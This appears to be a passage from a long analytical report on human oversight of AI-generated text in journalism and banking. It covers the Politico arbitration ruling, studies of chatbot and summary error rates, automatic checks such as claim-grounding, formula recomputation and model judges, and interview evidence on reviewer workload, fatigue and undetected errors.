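Management argued that Report-Builder lay outside the newsroom. The argument has some basis, because the oversight clause covers AI used in newsgathering, and a tool that builds reports from published articles gathers little news. But subscribers received a report under Politico's name that cited its reporters, and had no reason to care which department built it. If the defence had succeeded, a publisher could have avoided the clause by giving its AI tools to the product team.

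In November 2025, the arbitrator ruled against Politico on both tools. The company had not given the union the required notice or a chance to bargain, and it had published the tools' output without human oversight. The arbitrator found factual errors and missing context in the summaries and "glaring errors" in the reports. The arbitrator wrote that AI wins if the goal is speed, but that AI as Politico had used it could not rival "the hallmarks of human output, which are accuracy and reliability". This account comes from the winning side, which had an interest in presenting the ruling broadly.

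In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, the NewsGuild reported. Article 50 of the EU AI Act would have produced a weaker result, because it lets a publisher put out unreviewed AI summaries as long as it labels them. A label would not have satisfied Politico's contract.

Human oversight was a fairly easy issue in this case because nobody had reviewed the text. If an editor had glanced at each report for ten seconds, the union would have had to argue that a glance isn't oversight, and the clause, as the NewsGuild describes it, sets no standard for how thorough oversight must be. The requirement to meet Politico's ethical standards would have helped, since it concerns the content. The notice period might have been the strongest part of the contract, because whether the company gave 60 days' notice is a simple question of fact. It also gives journalists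 a chance to bargain over practical matters, such as how many AI texts one editor must check in a shift.

### False assurance and responsibility

Critics of fixed review duties argue that such duties can make AI less safe by giving people false confidence in it. A manager who knows that a person will check each output may introduce a tool sooner and use it more widely, and developers may test it less for the same reason.

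The residual errors formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a bank without reviewers uses AI for only 1,000 client notes a month, of which 5% contain an error. That leaves 50 faulty notes. A new rule then requires review, and the bank feels confident enough to use AI for 10,000 notes. Its overworked reviewers catch 40% of the errors:

residual errors = 10,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.40) = 300

The share of notes that are wrong has fallen from 5% to 3%, but the bank now has ten times as many AI-written notes, so six times as many faulty ones reach the database. The additional notes could still make the change worthwhile, but calling it safer would be misleading.

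Some experimental evidence supports the first step. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes a study in which participants could take advice on a prediction from an algorithm or from an equally accurate human. When they had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust the advice, that share rose by seven percentage points and they felt more confident in their predictions. Yet they adjusted the algorithm's advice less often than the human's, even though the two were almost identical. The study tested individuals, so it only suggests how a bank might behave.

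The EU's data protection supervisor also rejects several assumptions behind human oversight, including that automation does not influence human judgement and that human operators have the authority to decide (EDPS, 2025). The paper is about automated decisions that affect people's rights, but its objection to the second assumption also applies to a junior employee who must approve AI-written notes and has no power to delay them.

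A review duty also establishes who is responsible. With the Chicago summer guide, the freelancer trusted the AI, the syndicate trusted the freelancer and the newspaper trusted the syndicate. If the newspaper had been obliged to review the guide, it could not have shifted the blame to the syndicate or the freelancer, and its managers would have had a reason to pay someone to read the pages. In its guidelines, the Commission likewise asks publishers to make the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find. Under the OCC's framework, a bank generally remains accountable even when a supplier builds or hosts its AI.

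A simple duty is also easier to enforce than a standard of accuracy. Politico's union could show that nobody had edited the summaries without establishing an error rate or agreeing with management on what counts as an error. If the contract had required reviewers to catch 90% of errors, the two sides might have spent months arguing over the statistics.

This reply is convincing when the alternative is that nobody reviews the output, but less so when a company gives the duty to someone who can't carry it out. If one employee has to approve hundreds of notes a day, naming that employee as the reviewer mainly determines who gets disciplined for mistakes. Steptoe warns banks that "merely designating a human reviewer may not provide meaningful oversight".

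The objection therefore supports changing review duties more than abolishing them. Responsibility should rest with the organisation, which controls the workload, and the rules should cover whether reviewers have the time and authority to review properly. An examiner can check the time available with simple arithmetic. Someone who approves 400 notes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, assuming no breaks, and many of those notes summarise hour-long meetings.

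## Tests of the models and of automatic checks

An employee who has 72 seconds for each note would benefit from knowing how often the notes are wrong and what kind of mistake to look for. Researchers can't learn this from case reports, but they can measure it by giving a model a fixed set of tasks and grading every answer. The results depend heavily on the task and quickly become outdated. Most of the models in these tests are older or smaller than the best ones available in late 2026.

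### Chatbots answering questions about the news

The largest test on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries collected about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025, then graded them. Each broadcaster asked the same 30 questions, such as why the US had bombed Yemen, and told the chatbots to use its own reporting where possible.

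The EBU found at least one significant issue in 45% of the 2,709 graded answers to these shared questions. The most common was poor sourcing (31%), such as a link to a page that did not support the claim. About 20% had significant problems with accuracy, and 14% lacked important context. The accuracy figure is the closest to a hallucination rate, since an answer with a bad link can still be true, but it also includes outdated information.

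Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots. Without Gemini, the overall share would have been about 34%. Results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing issues, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The chatbots declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

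The figures are a poor guide to newsroom tools because they come from tests of free public chatbots, which have to find their own sources on the web. The model at Bergens Tidende only has to shorten a finished article that it is given. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they compete with chatbots for audiences and want regulators to act.

The chatbots have probably improved since. In the BBC's own results, 37% of answers had significant issues, down from 51% in its earlier study, published in February 2025. According to the investment newsletter klementoninvesting, The New York Times later tested the AI Overviews in Google's search results and found them accurate 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, but 56% of the correct answers came with no source or an irrelevant one. DW, which took part in the broadcasters' study, wrote in its summary, *News Integrity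 in AI Assistants*, that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No 2026 repeat seems to have appeared.

### Reporters' questions about a set of documents

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports a test closer to newsroom work. The researchers collected 300 documents about the US attempt to ban TikTok, nearly all of them news articles and legal documents, and asked three tools questions a reporter might ask. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to specific testimony in named court cases. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM in July 2025 and ChatGPT, running GPT-5, in August. One researcher checked the answers sentence by sentence.

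Of the 40 answers, 12 contained a hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% (2 of 15 answers) for NotebookLM, which cites a passage for each part of its answer. Because NotebookLM gave so few answers, chance could explain some of the difference.

The kinds of error are more useful than the error rates. A few answers contained invented quotations, but the tools rarely got names or numbers wrong. They often dropped attributions, for example by stating a senator's opinion from a hearing as a fact about TikTok. They also often described documents in ways the text did not support, such as claiming that a document was written for a general audience. In one of the worst cases, ChatGPT presented the TikTok ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that did not appear in the document it cited.

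An editor who checks only names, dates and figures would miss most of these errors. To catch a lost attribution, the editor has to go back to the document and see who made the claim. This check matters most in the legal stories where reporters are most likely to use such tools, because an allegation printed as fact can be defamatory.

General benchmarks often fail to reflect how people in a profession use AI models, so a newsroom that wants an error rate for its own tool will probably have to measure it itself. For *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (2025), Li, Hagar and colleagues held a workshop with 23 US journalism practitioners to design tests for six newsroom tasks, including summarising and fact-checking. The participants found it hard to turn their tasks into something a test could score.

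### When a summary changes the investment advice

In finance, a summary can do harm even when every sentence in it is true. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, used about 300 transcripts of earnings calls and the sections of about 300 quarterly filings by large US companies in which managers discuss their results. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each text to bullet points, at 4% to 5% of its original length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged, first from the full text and again from the summary, whether the company's prospects looked bearish, neutral or bullish (roughly sell, hold or buy).

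Models sometimes change their verdicts even without a summary, so the researchers also had them read the full text again. The table shows how often the verdict differed from the original, averaged over the two models.

| What the model read the second time | Filings | Earnings calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written with instructions to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
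| The better of two such summaries, chosen by checking them against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Summarising a filing first therefore changed the advice more than four times as often as rereading it. Dropped caveats seem to be a main cause. Lee and colleagues sorted the facts in each document into headline results, context (such as caveats and comparisons) and boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers put the missing context back into summaries that had changed the verdict, the original verdict returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts restored it in only 16% to 19%.

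An analyst who checks every bullet point against the filing could find each one accurate and still approve a misleading summary. To notice a missing caveat, the analyst has to read parts of the filing that the summary does not mention. Asking the model to keep caveats is easy and helps, but the advice still changed for about a fifth of the documents.

The test used small, inexpensive models, and stronger models may lose less. Models also gave all the verdicts, so it is unclear how often the summary would lead a human analyst to change a recommendation. The researchers did not establish which verdict was right.

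### Questions about company finances

Scores on financial questions vary too much by task for a single error rate to be meaningful. *BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on questions from users of real financial platforms. The model averaged 61.5%, below the 84.8% that the researchers consider necessary for business use. It scored 89.2% on financial calculations but 32.1% on predicting a share's closing price, which no source document contains. Reviewers checking calculations would therefore find far fewer errors than they would expect from the average.

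A much stronger result came in November 2026 from *FormaFin* (Hall and Eiers, 2026), which tested models on loan agreements that US companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The models had to work out whether a borrower was meeting the loan terms and how much room it had left under them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 97.0% of 2,527 questions correctly.

This score of 97%, or about one wrong answer in 33, is probably somewhat too high. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also produced one of the two sets of interpretations behind the reference answers, and the researchers kept only the clauses on which both sets agreed. They made up the borrowers' figures too, so the questions were tidier than a real filing.

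Open-ended analysis produces a wider range of mistakes. For *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), who work at Spain's securities regulator, had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 companies in the country's main share index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. Some answers used the wrong company's accounts, such as those of Amadeus Fire, a German firm, instead of those of Amadeus, the Spanish travel-technology company. Others combined one year's earnings with another year's share price, or treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign when it may mean the share is cheap.

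Most of the errors could be detected only by checking a source, but a few were visible without one, such as an average outside the range of the two numbers it came from. The researchers gave no error rates, because these depend so much on the prompt and the model, but they saw clear improvement over the ten months. A model could also keep using a wrong figure after acknowledging the mistake, which bears directly on automatic checking.

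### Three checks that run before the human

Software can check some of a model's output before a person sees it. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares each claim in an answer with the filing it came from. Hall and Eiers recompute figures by formula. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) ranks answers by how doubtful they look, so that people can spend their time on the most doubtful ones.

| Check | Answers tested | Errors caught | Correct items flagged |
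| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing claims with the source (FinGround) | GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 6% |
| Recomputing figures (FormaFin) | Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96% to 99.7% | 4% to 6% |
| Sending the most doubtful 20% of answers to a person (Wang) | Qwen3-8B | 45%, if the person recognises every error | About 9% |

The figures are not directly comparable because the checks were tested on different questions and models. Recomputing works best, but only for rules that can be written as a formula, so it can't be used for most news summaries and client notes.

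### Comparing each claim with its source

FinGround splits an answer into individual claims and finds the passage or table cell in the filing that bears on each one. It then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Calculated figures, such as profit margins, may not appear in the filing. To check them, the software picks from 47 financial formulas, takes the inputs from the filing's tables and recalculates the figures.

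With that extra step, FinGround caught all the errors in a set of 200 calculated claims, while a general-purpose checker caught 57%. But the catch rate fell to 71% when a false number was within 5% of the true one, for example $4.3 billion instead of $4.2 billion. About half the false alarms involved cautious wording such as "approximately".

FinGround can also rewrite the claims it rejects, but in a test of 300 rewritten claims, about 4% contained a new error. A bank might do better to show the analyst the original claim next to the conflicting figure.

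Guo and colleagues tried the system for four weeks with 24 equity research and compliance analysts at one financial firm. The analysts asked 1,847 questions about 43 filings. They liked the links to the exact table cell, which let them verify a figure in seconds instead of minutes. Twenty of the 24 rated the system at least four out of five. The reported false positive rate was again about 6%.

The analysts reported 27 errors that FinGround had missed. The paper gives a miss rate of 3.8%, but 27 is 1.5% of 1,847. The paper doesn't specify what total it used for the rate. A rate of 3.8% would imply a total of about 710, which might be the number of faulty claims.

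Of the 27 known misses, 56% involved calculations, even though FinGround did very well on calculations in the laboratory. In these cases, the search had not retrieved the figures required for the calculation, such as the revenue and costs needed to recompute a margin.

The count leaves out errors that neither FinGround nor an analyst noticed. If the analysts spotted only half of what the software missed, it missed 54 errors, not 27. The share involving calculations may also be higher, since the researchers consider wrong calculated figures the hardest errors for people to catch. This is a problem when a person checks what the software has passed, because some of the remaining errors are also hard for people to catch.

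The researchers worry about automation bias. An analyst who sees "supported" next to a claim may stop checking it, although the label means only that the claim matches the passage the software found.

### Recomputing figures by formula

Many loan agreements contain covenants, which are financial conditions the borrower must keep to. One might limit total debt to three times annual earnings. Suppose a borrower owes $300 million and earns $120 million a year. Its debt is 2.5 times its earnings, so it complies, and the lender can work out how much room is left:

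earnings could fall by 1 − 300 ÷ (3 × 120) = 16.7%

debt could rise by (3 × 120) − 300 = $60 million

FormaFin uses a small language model to translate each covenant into a formula once. A conventional program called a solver then does the arithmetic whenever new figures arrive. To check another model's answer, FormaFin compares it with the solver's and flags any difference. Using a solver makes arithmetic errors almost impossible, but an error in the formula would affect every later check of that covenant.

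To guard against this, Hall and Eiers trained two versions of the translating model and used the solver to test whether their formulas always gave the same result. The formulas matched for 92% of the covenants. For these, the software flagged at most 0.8% of correct answers and caught at least 94% of the errors. An analyst would review the remaining 8% of covenants. Matching formulas could still be wrong, since 19 of the 132 matching pairs differed from the reference in some situations, mostly around the date a limit took effect.

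As the model improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got about 76 of the 2,527 questions wrong. Without the matching requirement, the check would flag about 72 of those errors but also about 140 correct answers, so two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. Mistral-7B got three-quarters of the questions wrong, and fewer than 2% of the flags on its answers would be false alarms. An analyst using the better model therefore has good reason to expect that a flag is mistaken, and may start dismissing flags too quickly.

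### Sending doubtful answers to a person

Where no formula exists, a company can at least choose which answers people read. One way is to ask the model whether its answer is true. Wang compared this with a probe, a small statistical program that uses the model's internal activity while it writes to estimate whether the answer is wrong. Wang tested three small models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on questions that required calculations from company filings.

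Qwen3-8B got 30% of the questions wrong. A reviewer who read a random 20% of its answers would find 20% of the errors. The reviewer would find 37% by reading the 20% of answers that the model rated most doubtful, and 45% by reading the 20% that the probe ranked worst. Reading the 30% that the probe ranked worst would raise this to 58%.

In 1,000 answers, about 300 would be wrong. The 200 that the probe ranked worst would contain about 135 of those errors and 65 correct answers, or 9% of all the correct ones. If a reviewer checked only those 200 and caught 80% of the errors in them, the reviewer would correct about 108 errors and about 192 would remain.

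The probe's main advantage was in catching the model's confident errors. Wang had each model answer the same question eight more times and called an answer confident if all eight agreed with the original. On one set of questions, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. At a 20% budget, the probe found 40% of Qwen3-8B's confident errors, compared with 23% for the model's own rating. For Llama-3.1-8B, which was confident less often, the probe hardly improved the overall share of errors found.

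Most newsrooms and many banks could not use this method, because it needs access to the model's internals, and companies such as OpenAI provide only the output. The probe also worked much worse on a different set of financial questions, so a company would have to retrain it for each task.

A common alternative is to run the same request several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Researchers at the bank BNY tested this method on several models, including GPT-5.4 (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026, *From Tokens to Semantics*). It was almost useless for financial summaries, because a model that confuses two companies once will often do so every time. The researchers wrote short texts with similar company names and figures, and in 99% of the cases where the model hallucinated, all its answers had the same meaning.

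That result may be partly due to how the software judged meaning. It used cosine similarity, the measure of likeness that Morgan Stanley's team had found uninformative. Still, when a reporter or adviser asks the model again and gets the same answer, that is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Pawar and colleagues tried 13 methods, and none was best on every task. For the financial summaries, allowing false alarms on 15% of correct outputs instead of 5% hardly increased the number of errors found.

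### How model judges work and fail

Model judges, which VG and Bank of America both use, are more flexible than other automatic checks. A judge is a language model that receives the output, usually with the source and a list of criteria, and writes a verdict. The verdict can also be wrong, because the judge generates it the same way a language model generates any other text.

Developers often report how frequently a judge agrees with human experts, but this figure can be misleading. If 95% of summaries are correct, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time and catches no errors. Wang avoided this problem by giving GPT-5.4-mini 60 answers that a simple grading program had marked correct and 60 it had marked wrong. The judge rejected 56 of the wrong answers (a 93% catch rate) and six of the correct ones (a 10% false alarm rate). Many of the disagreements concerned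 units and similar conventions, and the judge's verdicts on these also changed from one run to the next.

Even at those rates, a judge checking 1,000 summaries, 50 of them faulty, would reject about 47 faulty summaries and 95 sound ones, so most of its rejections would be mistakes. It would let three faulty summaries through.

AI judges have particular trouble with ambiguous material. In the FinGround study, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as a panel of three finance experts on 94% of 200 examples. The 12 disagreements involved hedged statements about risk, figures that a company later restated, and implied time periods. A human reviewer would also need to read the source carefully in these cases.

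Judges can also miss small errors because they read an answer without working it out. When Hall and Eiers trained their translating model, they tried having Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge its formulas and having the solver test them. The model trained with the solver was 94.8% accurate, and the one trained with the judge was 91.4% accurate. The remaining errors were mistakes such as a wrong threshold, which is easy to miss when reading but shows up when someone tests a number close to the limit.

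Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 10% of errors, all three will miss only one error in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same errors. Models from one developer are likely to have more in common than models from different developers, and the FormaFin tests give some support for mixing them. When both versions of the translating model came from the same family, their formulas matched for 92% of covenants, and the matching formulas gave correct answers 98.4% of the time. Pairs from different families matched for only 78% to 79% of covenants, but their matching formulas were right at least 99.9% of the time. With mixed pairs, the analyst would have to review about a fifth of the covenants instead of 8%.

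## What observation of review at work shows

Automatic checks leave some answers for people to review, but researchers have rarely watched people do this. Most of the evidence comes from interviews in which reporters, editors and bankers describe their own checking.

### What a check costs in Bergen

The most favourable account, Trattner's report from Norway, relies on estimates by the development editor of Bergens Tidende, a newspaper that helps fund Trattner's research centre. The editor estimated that reporters take a few seconds to two minutes to check an AI-written short version, compared with three to five minutes to write one by hand.

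Taking the middle of each range, the reporter spends about one minute checking instead of four minutes writing. About one version in ten needs a fix. If each fix takes as long as writing the text from scratch, the saving is:

reporter's time saved per story = 4 − 1 − (0.1 × 4) = 2.6 minutes

The editor spends about another minute and a half reading the AI version. If the editor would read a handwritten version just as carefully, that time makes no difference to the comparison. If the editor reads only the AI versions, the saving falls to 1.1 minutes per story. Across the newspaper's 15 to 20 stories a day, the newsroom saves between 17 and 52 minutes. With the slowest checks and the fastest writing in the editor's ranges, the newsroom would lose more than a minute per story.

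The check takes little time, then, but the writing it replaced didn't take long either. Trattner contrasts this with two surveys of office workers. In one, by the software company Workday, employees of large companies spent nearly 40% of the time AI saved them on rework. In the other, by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford, people spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't. Trattner's explanation is that an office worker often checks a colleague's work and first has to find out what a correct answer would look like. The office documents were also longer, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

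Claims about whether AI saves time on whole articles conflict. Chris Quinn, who edits The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, says that letting AI draft articles frees a workday per reporter each week, according to The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*. Staff review the drafts, so the net saving depends on how long the review takes. Some AI experiments at the Swedish daily Aftonbladet and elsewhere took more time than they saved, according to News Machines, which draws on the experience of Martin Schori, the paper's former AI director.

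Even a brief check can be worthwhile. In September 2023, VG published an AI summary saying that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. Haaland had posed as a Viking for a photographer, and the model had misread a word, according to Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*. Anyone who had read the article would have caught the mistake in seconds. Norwegian newsrooms responded by having a person check AI output before publication.

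### Checkers who don't know the subject

Bergens Tidende gives the check to the person best prepared for it. For Reisjå and Løvlie (2026), in *The GenAI Catch-22*, journalists at four larger Norwegian newsrooms described work in which the checker often knew much less. The researchers held 13 interviews with nine people at the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspapers VG and Dagbladet, before and after the parliamentary election of September 2025. (Reisjå was on study leave from NRK and had once worked for VG. Løvlie had no connection to the people interviewed.)

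All four newsrooms published a quiz that matched voters with parties, and all used AI in making it. These quizzes reach a large audience. Users completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times in an election with 3.2 million votes.

TV2 assigned its quiz to a student intern because the experienced political journalists were busy with other work. She had training in how to assess AI output and used two tools to search and summarise the party programmes. She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong, but not always when it looked right, so she could miss false answers that seemed plausible. The quiz had four or five errors, which she attributed mainly to her own checking.

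One AI-generated question contained the phrase "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use as an argument. The intern didn't know this, and removed the phrase after a colleague, an economics journalist, read a draft and caught the problem.

NRK's quiz maker was the most experienced of those interviewed and ended up using AI the least. He had planned to rely on it heavily, but found errors, some serious, and decided that correcting its suggestions took longer than doing the work himself. By then NRK had added more parties and questions because it expected AI to speed things up, and he was left with what he called "an insane amount of work".

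His experience suggests that checking can take a lot of work even for someone who knows the subject. A quiz answer is only a few words long, but it is based on a party programme, and 22 parties were running. To confirm that a party opposes a tax, the checker has to find the right passage and make sure no other passage qualifies it. The reporter in Bergen has already done the equivalent work before there is a summary to check.

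TV2's AI manager said the quiz had taken less time than in earlier years. Some of that saving may have come from missed checks. The intern said she would have preferred to do the work by hand if she'd had time.

Experience seems to matter in finance too. In a field study of accountants by Choi and Xie, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants tended to step in when the software flagged its output as uncertain, while junior staff were more likely to accept it. A bank that sends its most doubtful AI answers to a person therefore needs to consider how experienced that person is.

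Reisjå and Løvlie see a longer-term danger, which they call a Catch-22. Newsrooms depend on experienced journalists to catch AI errors, but if AI does more of the routine work, fewer journalists will gain that experience. The closest precedent is in aviation. According to Social Europe, pilots who relied on automation had lost some of their skills, and in 2013 US regulators asked airlines to give them more manual flying. The interviews show that one broadcaster gave an inexperienced person a job she might not have had without AI, but they covered only ten months, which is too short to establish whether journalists' skills are declining.

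Research in the Netherlands was more reassuring. In *On Controlled Change* (2025), Dodds and colleagues interviewed journalists there and concluded that they were adopting AI deliberately, as a supplement to their own expertise. Three of the Norwegian newsrooms also showed some of this restraint when they dropped plans for election chatbots, partly because the answers weren't accurate enough. The two findings are compatible if managers examine a new public product closely but pay less attention to how an intern uses a search tool.

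### Claims that are easy to trace

A checker who doesn't know the material can still work quickly if each claim leads straight to its source. The New York Times relied on this in early 2026, when the US Justice Department released about three million pages of documents on the late financier Jeffrey Epstein, more than any reporter could read. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool the newspaper built to search them. The tool turns a reporter's question into database queries and returns a report that cites individual documents.

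The newspaper told its reporters not to trust any statistics from the tool and to verify each finding against the cited document. By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked 4,500 questions. The tool also produced about 60 longer reports, mostly on named people, and at least 20 of them contributed to published articles. Nguyen and colleagues, who built the tool, report that most of the leads failed verification.

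This is good evidence that the reporters rejected AI output. It doesn't give an error rate, because a lead can fail even when the AI output is accurate. For example, a document may contain the allegation that the tool found, but the reporter may find no proof of it. Checking the cited pages also doesn't reveal relevant pages that the search missed.

Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper in the Norwegian town of Røros, has tried AI on hundreds of stories since January 2026. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (2026), its editor, Liv Maren Mæhre Vold, and a colleague report a wider range of faults than Bergens Tidende does. (Jan Stian Vold, who gave the Bergen estimates, is a different editor.) The models invented quotations, mixed up dates and sums, left out important context and stated conclusions with more certainty than the sources supported.

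Several times, the newspaper Fjell-Ljom asked a model to summarize the minutes of a meeting and got a summary with quotations, although the minutes contained none. The substance wasn't exactly wrong, but nobody had said those words. Having the model check the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem, but it is unclear by how much, since the newspaper has not yet built tests it can repeat after each change. Fjell-Ljom also runs its models on its own computer to protect its sources, and accepts that they are not always as strong as commercial ones.

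An editor can expose an invented quotation just by searching the minutes for the words. Overstated certainty takes longer to catch, because the editor has to read enough of the document to judge how sure its writer was.

People can also skip easy checks. In *Three lessons IO's Editor-in-Chief learned from her AI colleague*, Elcke Vels (2026) describes asking a writing assistant for five European start-ups working on AI and energy. She was almost ready to publish the list when she looked the companies up and found that two were American and one was Israeli.

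### Too much to read

Even quick checks take a long time when there are thousands of them. During the election campaign, NRK wanted to analyse 10,000 TikTok videos for misleading claims. Its AI manager told Reisjå and Løvlie that nobody could go through 10,000 AI-generated fact-checks by hand, just as nobody could watch all the videos. Spending two minutes on each fact-check would take one person more than eight 40-hour weeks. NRK instead settled for studying which candidates' videos got the most engagement.

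The same problem arises when AI rewrites one article for many audiences. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, 2026), 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia discussed their use of AI. A manager at a German broadcaster predicted that journalists wouldn't be able to read every line of "a thousand versions". Others described limits they already face. An early-career journalist at a Chinese state-affiliated outlet said, "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far." The journalist could show that every sentence had a source, which doesn't confirm that the source is right.

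The people who organise the checking are also short of time. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, told the Reuters Institute that middle managers were already "super packed" with daily work and the quality of stories when she had to ask them to take on AI governance as well. The Indian site Scroll limits how much AI-assisted output its staff must review, which eases their load but means the site must either publish less of that material or find more reviewers.

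### Too little to find

Scroll's staff get tired because they have to examine so much material so closely. In banking, the more common worry is that reviewers will get bored. Patrick Hall, who teaches at George Washington University, told American Banker that if you check a system every day and never find anything wrong, "your brain will tune out". He thinks people are especially bad at finding an error that occurs once in 10,000 or once in a million outputs.

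If one output in 10,000 is faulty, a reviewer who reads 50 a day will come across an error about once every 200 working days. At Bergens Tidende, where one summary in ten needs a fix, a reporter who checks one summary a day will find a fault about every two weeks. That may be enough to keep the reporter alert for clumsy grammar, but probably not for hallucinations, which the newspaper's staff almost never see.

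Hall also described the opposite problem, using a hypothetical example in which an AI agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. He argued that companies have a commercial reason to advertise the three minutes and leave out the 11 hours. A fair comparison would set the combined time against the time a person needs to prepare and check the same documents without AI.

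Pay and targets can make inattention worse. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer told American Banker that employees rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. In her company's survey, 27% of bank professionals named misaligned incentives as the greatest human risk.

The evidence for boredom is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. Scroll's head of AI described fatigue among her own staff, whereas Hall and Duffus gave expert opinions about boredom in banks generally. Social Europe's essay makes a similar argument with an imagined editor who finds nothing wrong for a month and starts to skim. The idea that bored reviewers catch fewer errors is plausible and fits laboratory evidence on over-reliance, but none of these accounts tests it by following real bank reviewers over time.

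### Errors that everyone missed

People can describe only the errors that somebody noticed. When the development editor at Bergens Tidende estimates that one summary in ten needs a fix, the figure combines how often the model errs with how often the reporter or editor notices:

share fixed = error rate × catch rate

Staff who fix 10% of the summaries may be catching every fault, or 20% may be faulty and they may be catching only half, in which case one summary in ten goes out with a fault. Their work would feel much the same either way. As far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake in a summary. This makes large undetected errors less likely, since readers or the people in the stories would probably have complained, but it is much weaker evidence about missing caveats.

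Missing material is particularly easy to overlook. One person Yu and colleagues interviewed, who works at a Chinese media technology company, produces ten short versions of an article and checks them for factual accuracy. To see what such a check might miss, a researcher marked two to four pieces of essential information in each of 12 articles, including caveats and context, and a journalist cross-checked the choices. The team then had language models adapt the articles for five kinds of reader. The adapted versions kept every article's main idea but only about 75% of the essential information. Explicitly instructing the models to preserve the meaning raised that share by about five percentage points.

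An omission can also happen before there is any text to check. In another test, the researchers asked three AI systems about figures in a German investigation that was freely available online. Two failed to find the figures and the third gave wrong ones. All three answered correctly once they had the link. A reporter who had never heard of the investigation would not have known to supply the link.

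Reviewers who approve texts one at a time also miss faults that appear only across many texts. James Fletcher, who leads responsible AI at the BBC, gave the Reuters Institute the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often, a pattern visible across 10,000 texts but not in a single one.

### AI text in American newspapers

Outsiders can find some of the errors a newsroom missed by checking its published articles, but first they have to work out which articles AI helped to write. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the AI detector Pangram on about 186,000 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated.

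The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 8% for articles in English and 31% for those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Small newspapers probably have fewer editors, which would mean that AI text is most common where editors have the least time to check it.

Employees of the company that makes Pangram co-wrote the paper, and its figures depend on the software's accuracy. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly any journalist could have been using ChatGPT. At that rate, about 190 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be false alarms. In a separate sample, a rival detector, GPTZero, also flagged 78% of the articles that Pangram flagged, so the true share could be somewhat lower than 9%. A flag also doesn't show how a reporter used AI. In articles that Pangram labels as mixed,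 a reporter may have used AI to polish a few paragraphs.

Russell and colleagues read 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure in only seven, so very few readers would have known. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use.

The researchers then checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram labelled as AI-generated and 100 that it labelled as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the first group and five of the second. Typical errors included fabricated quotations, incorrect statistics and wrong dates. AI may not account for the whole difference, since the flagged articles were more likely to come from small papers and covered a different mix of topics.

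The 41% is one of the few available estimates of errors that remain at publication. It is a poor measure of how well reviewers work, because nobody outside these newspapers knows how many of the 100 articles had a human reviewer. Editors may have read every article and missed a great deal, or the figure may describe AI text that no one reviewed.

Norwegian newsrooms have also become less open about AI. In January 2025, all four in Reisjå and Løvlie's study required clear labels on AI-assisted content. By October, Dagbladet had dropped its labels because AI was involved in so many parts of the writing, and VG had adopted a vaguer rule. Both put a link to general information about AI at the bottom of every article. None of the four election quizzes carried a label.

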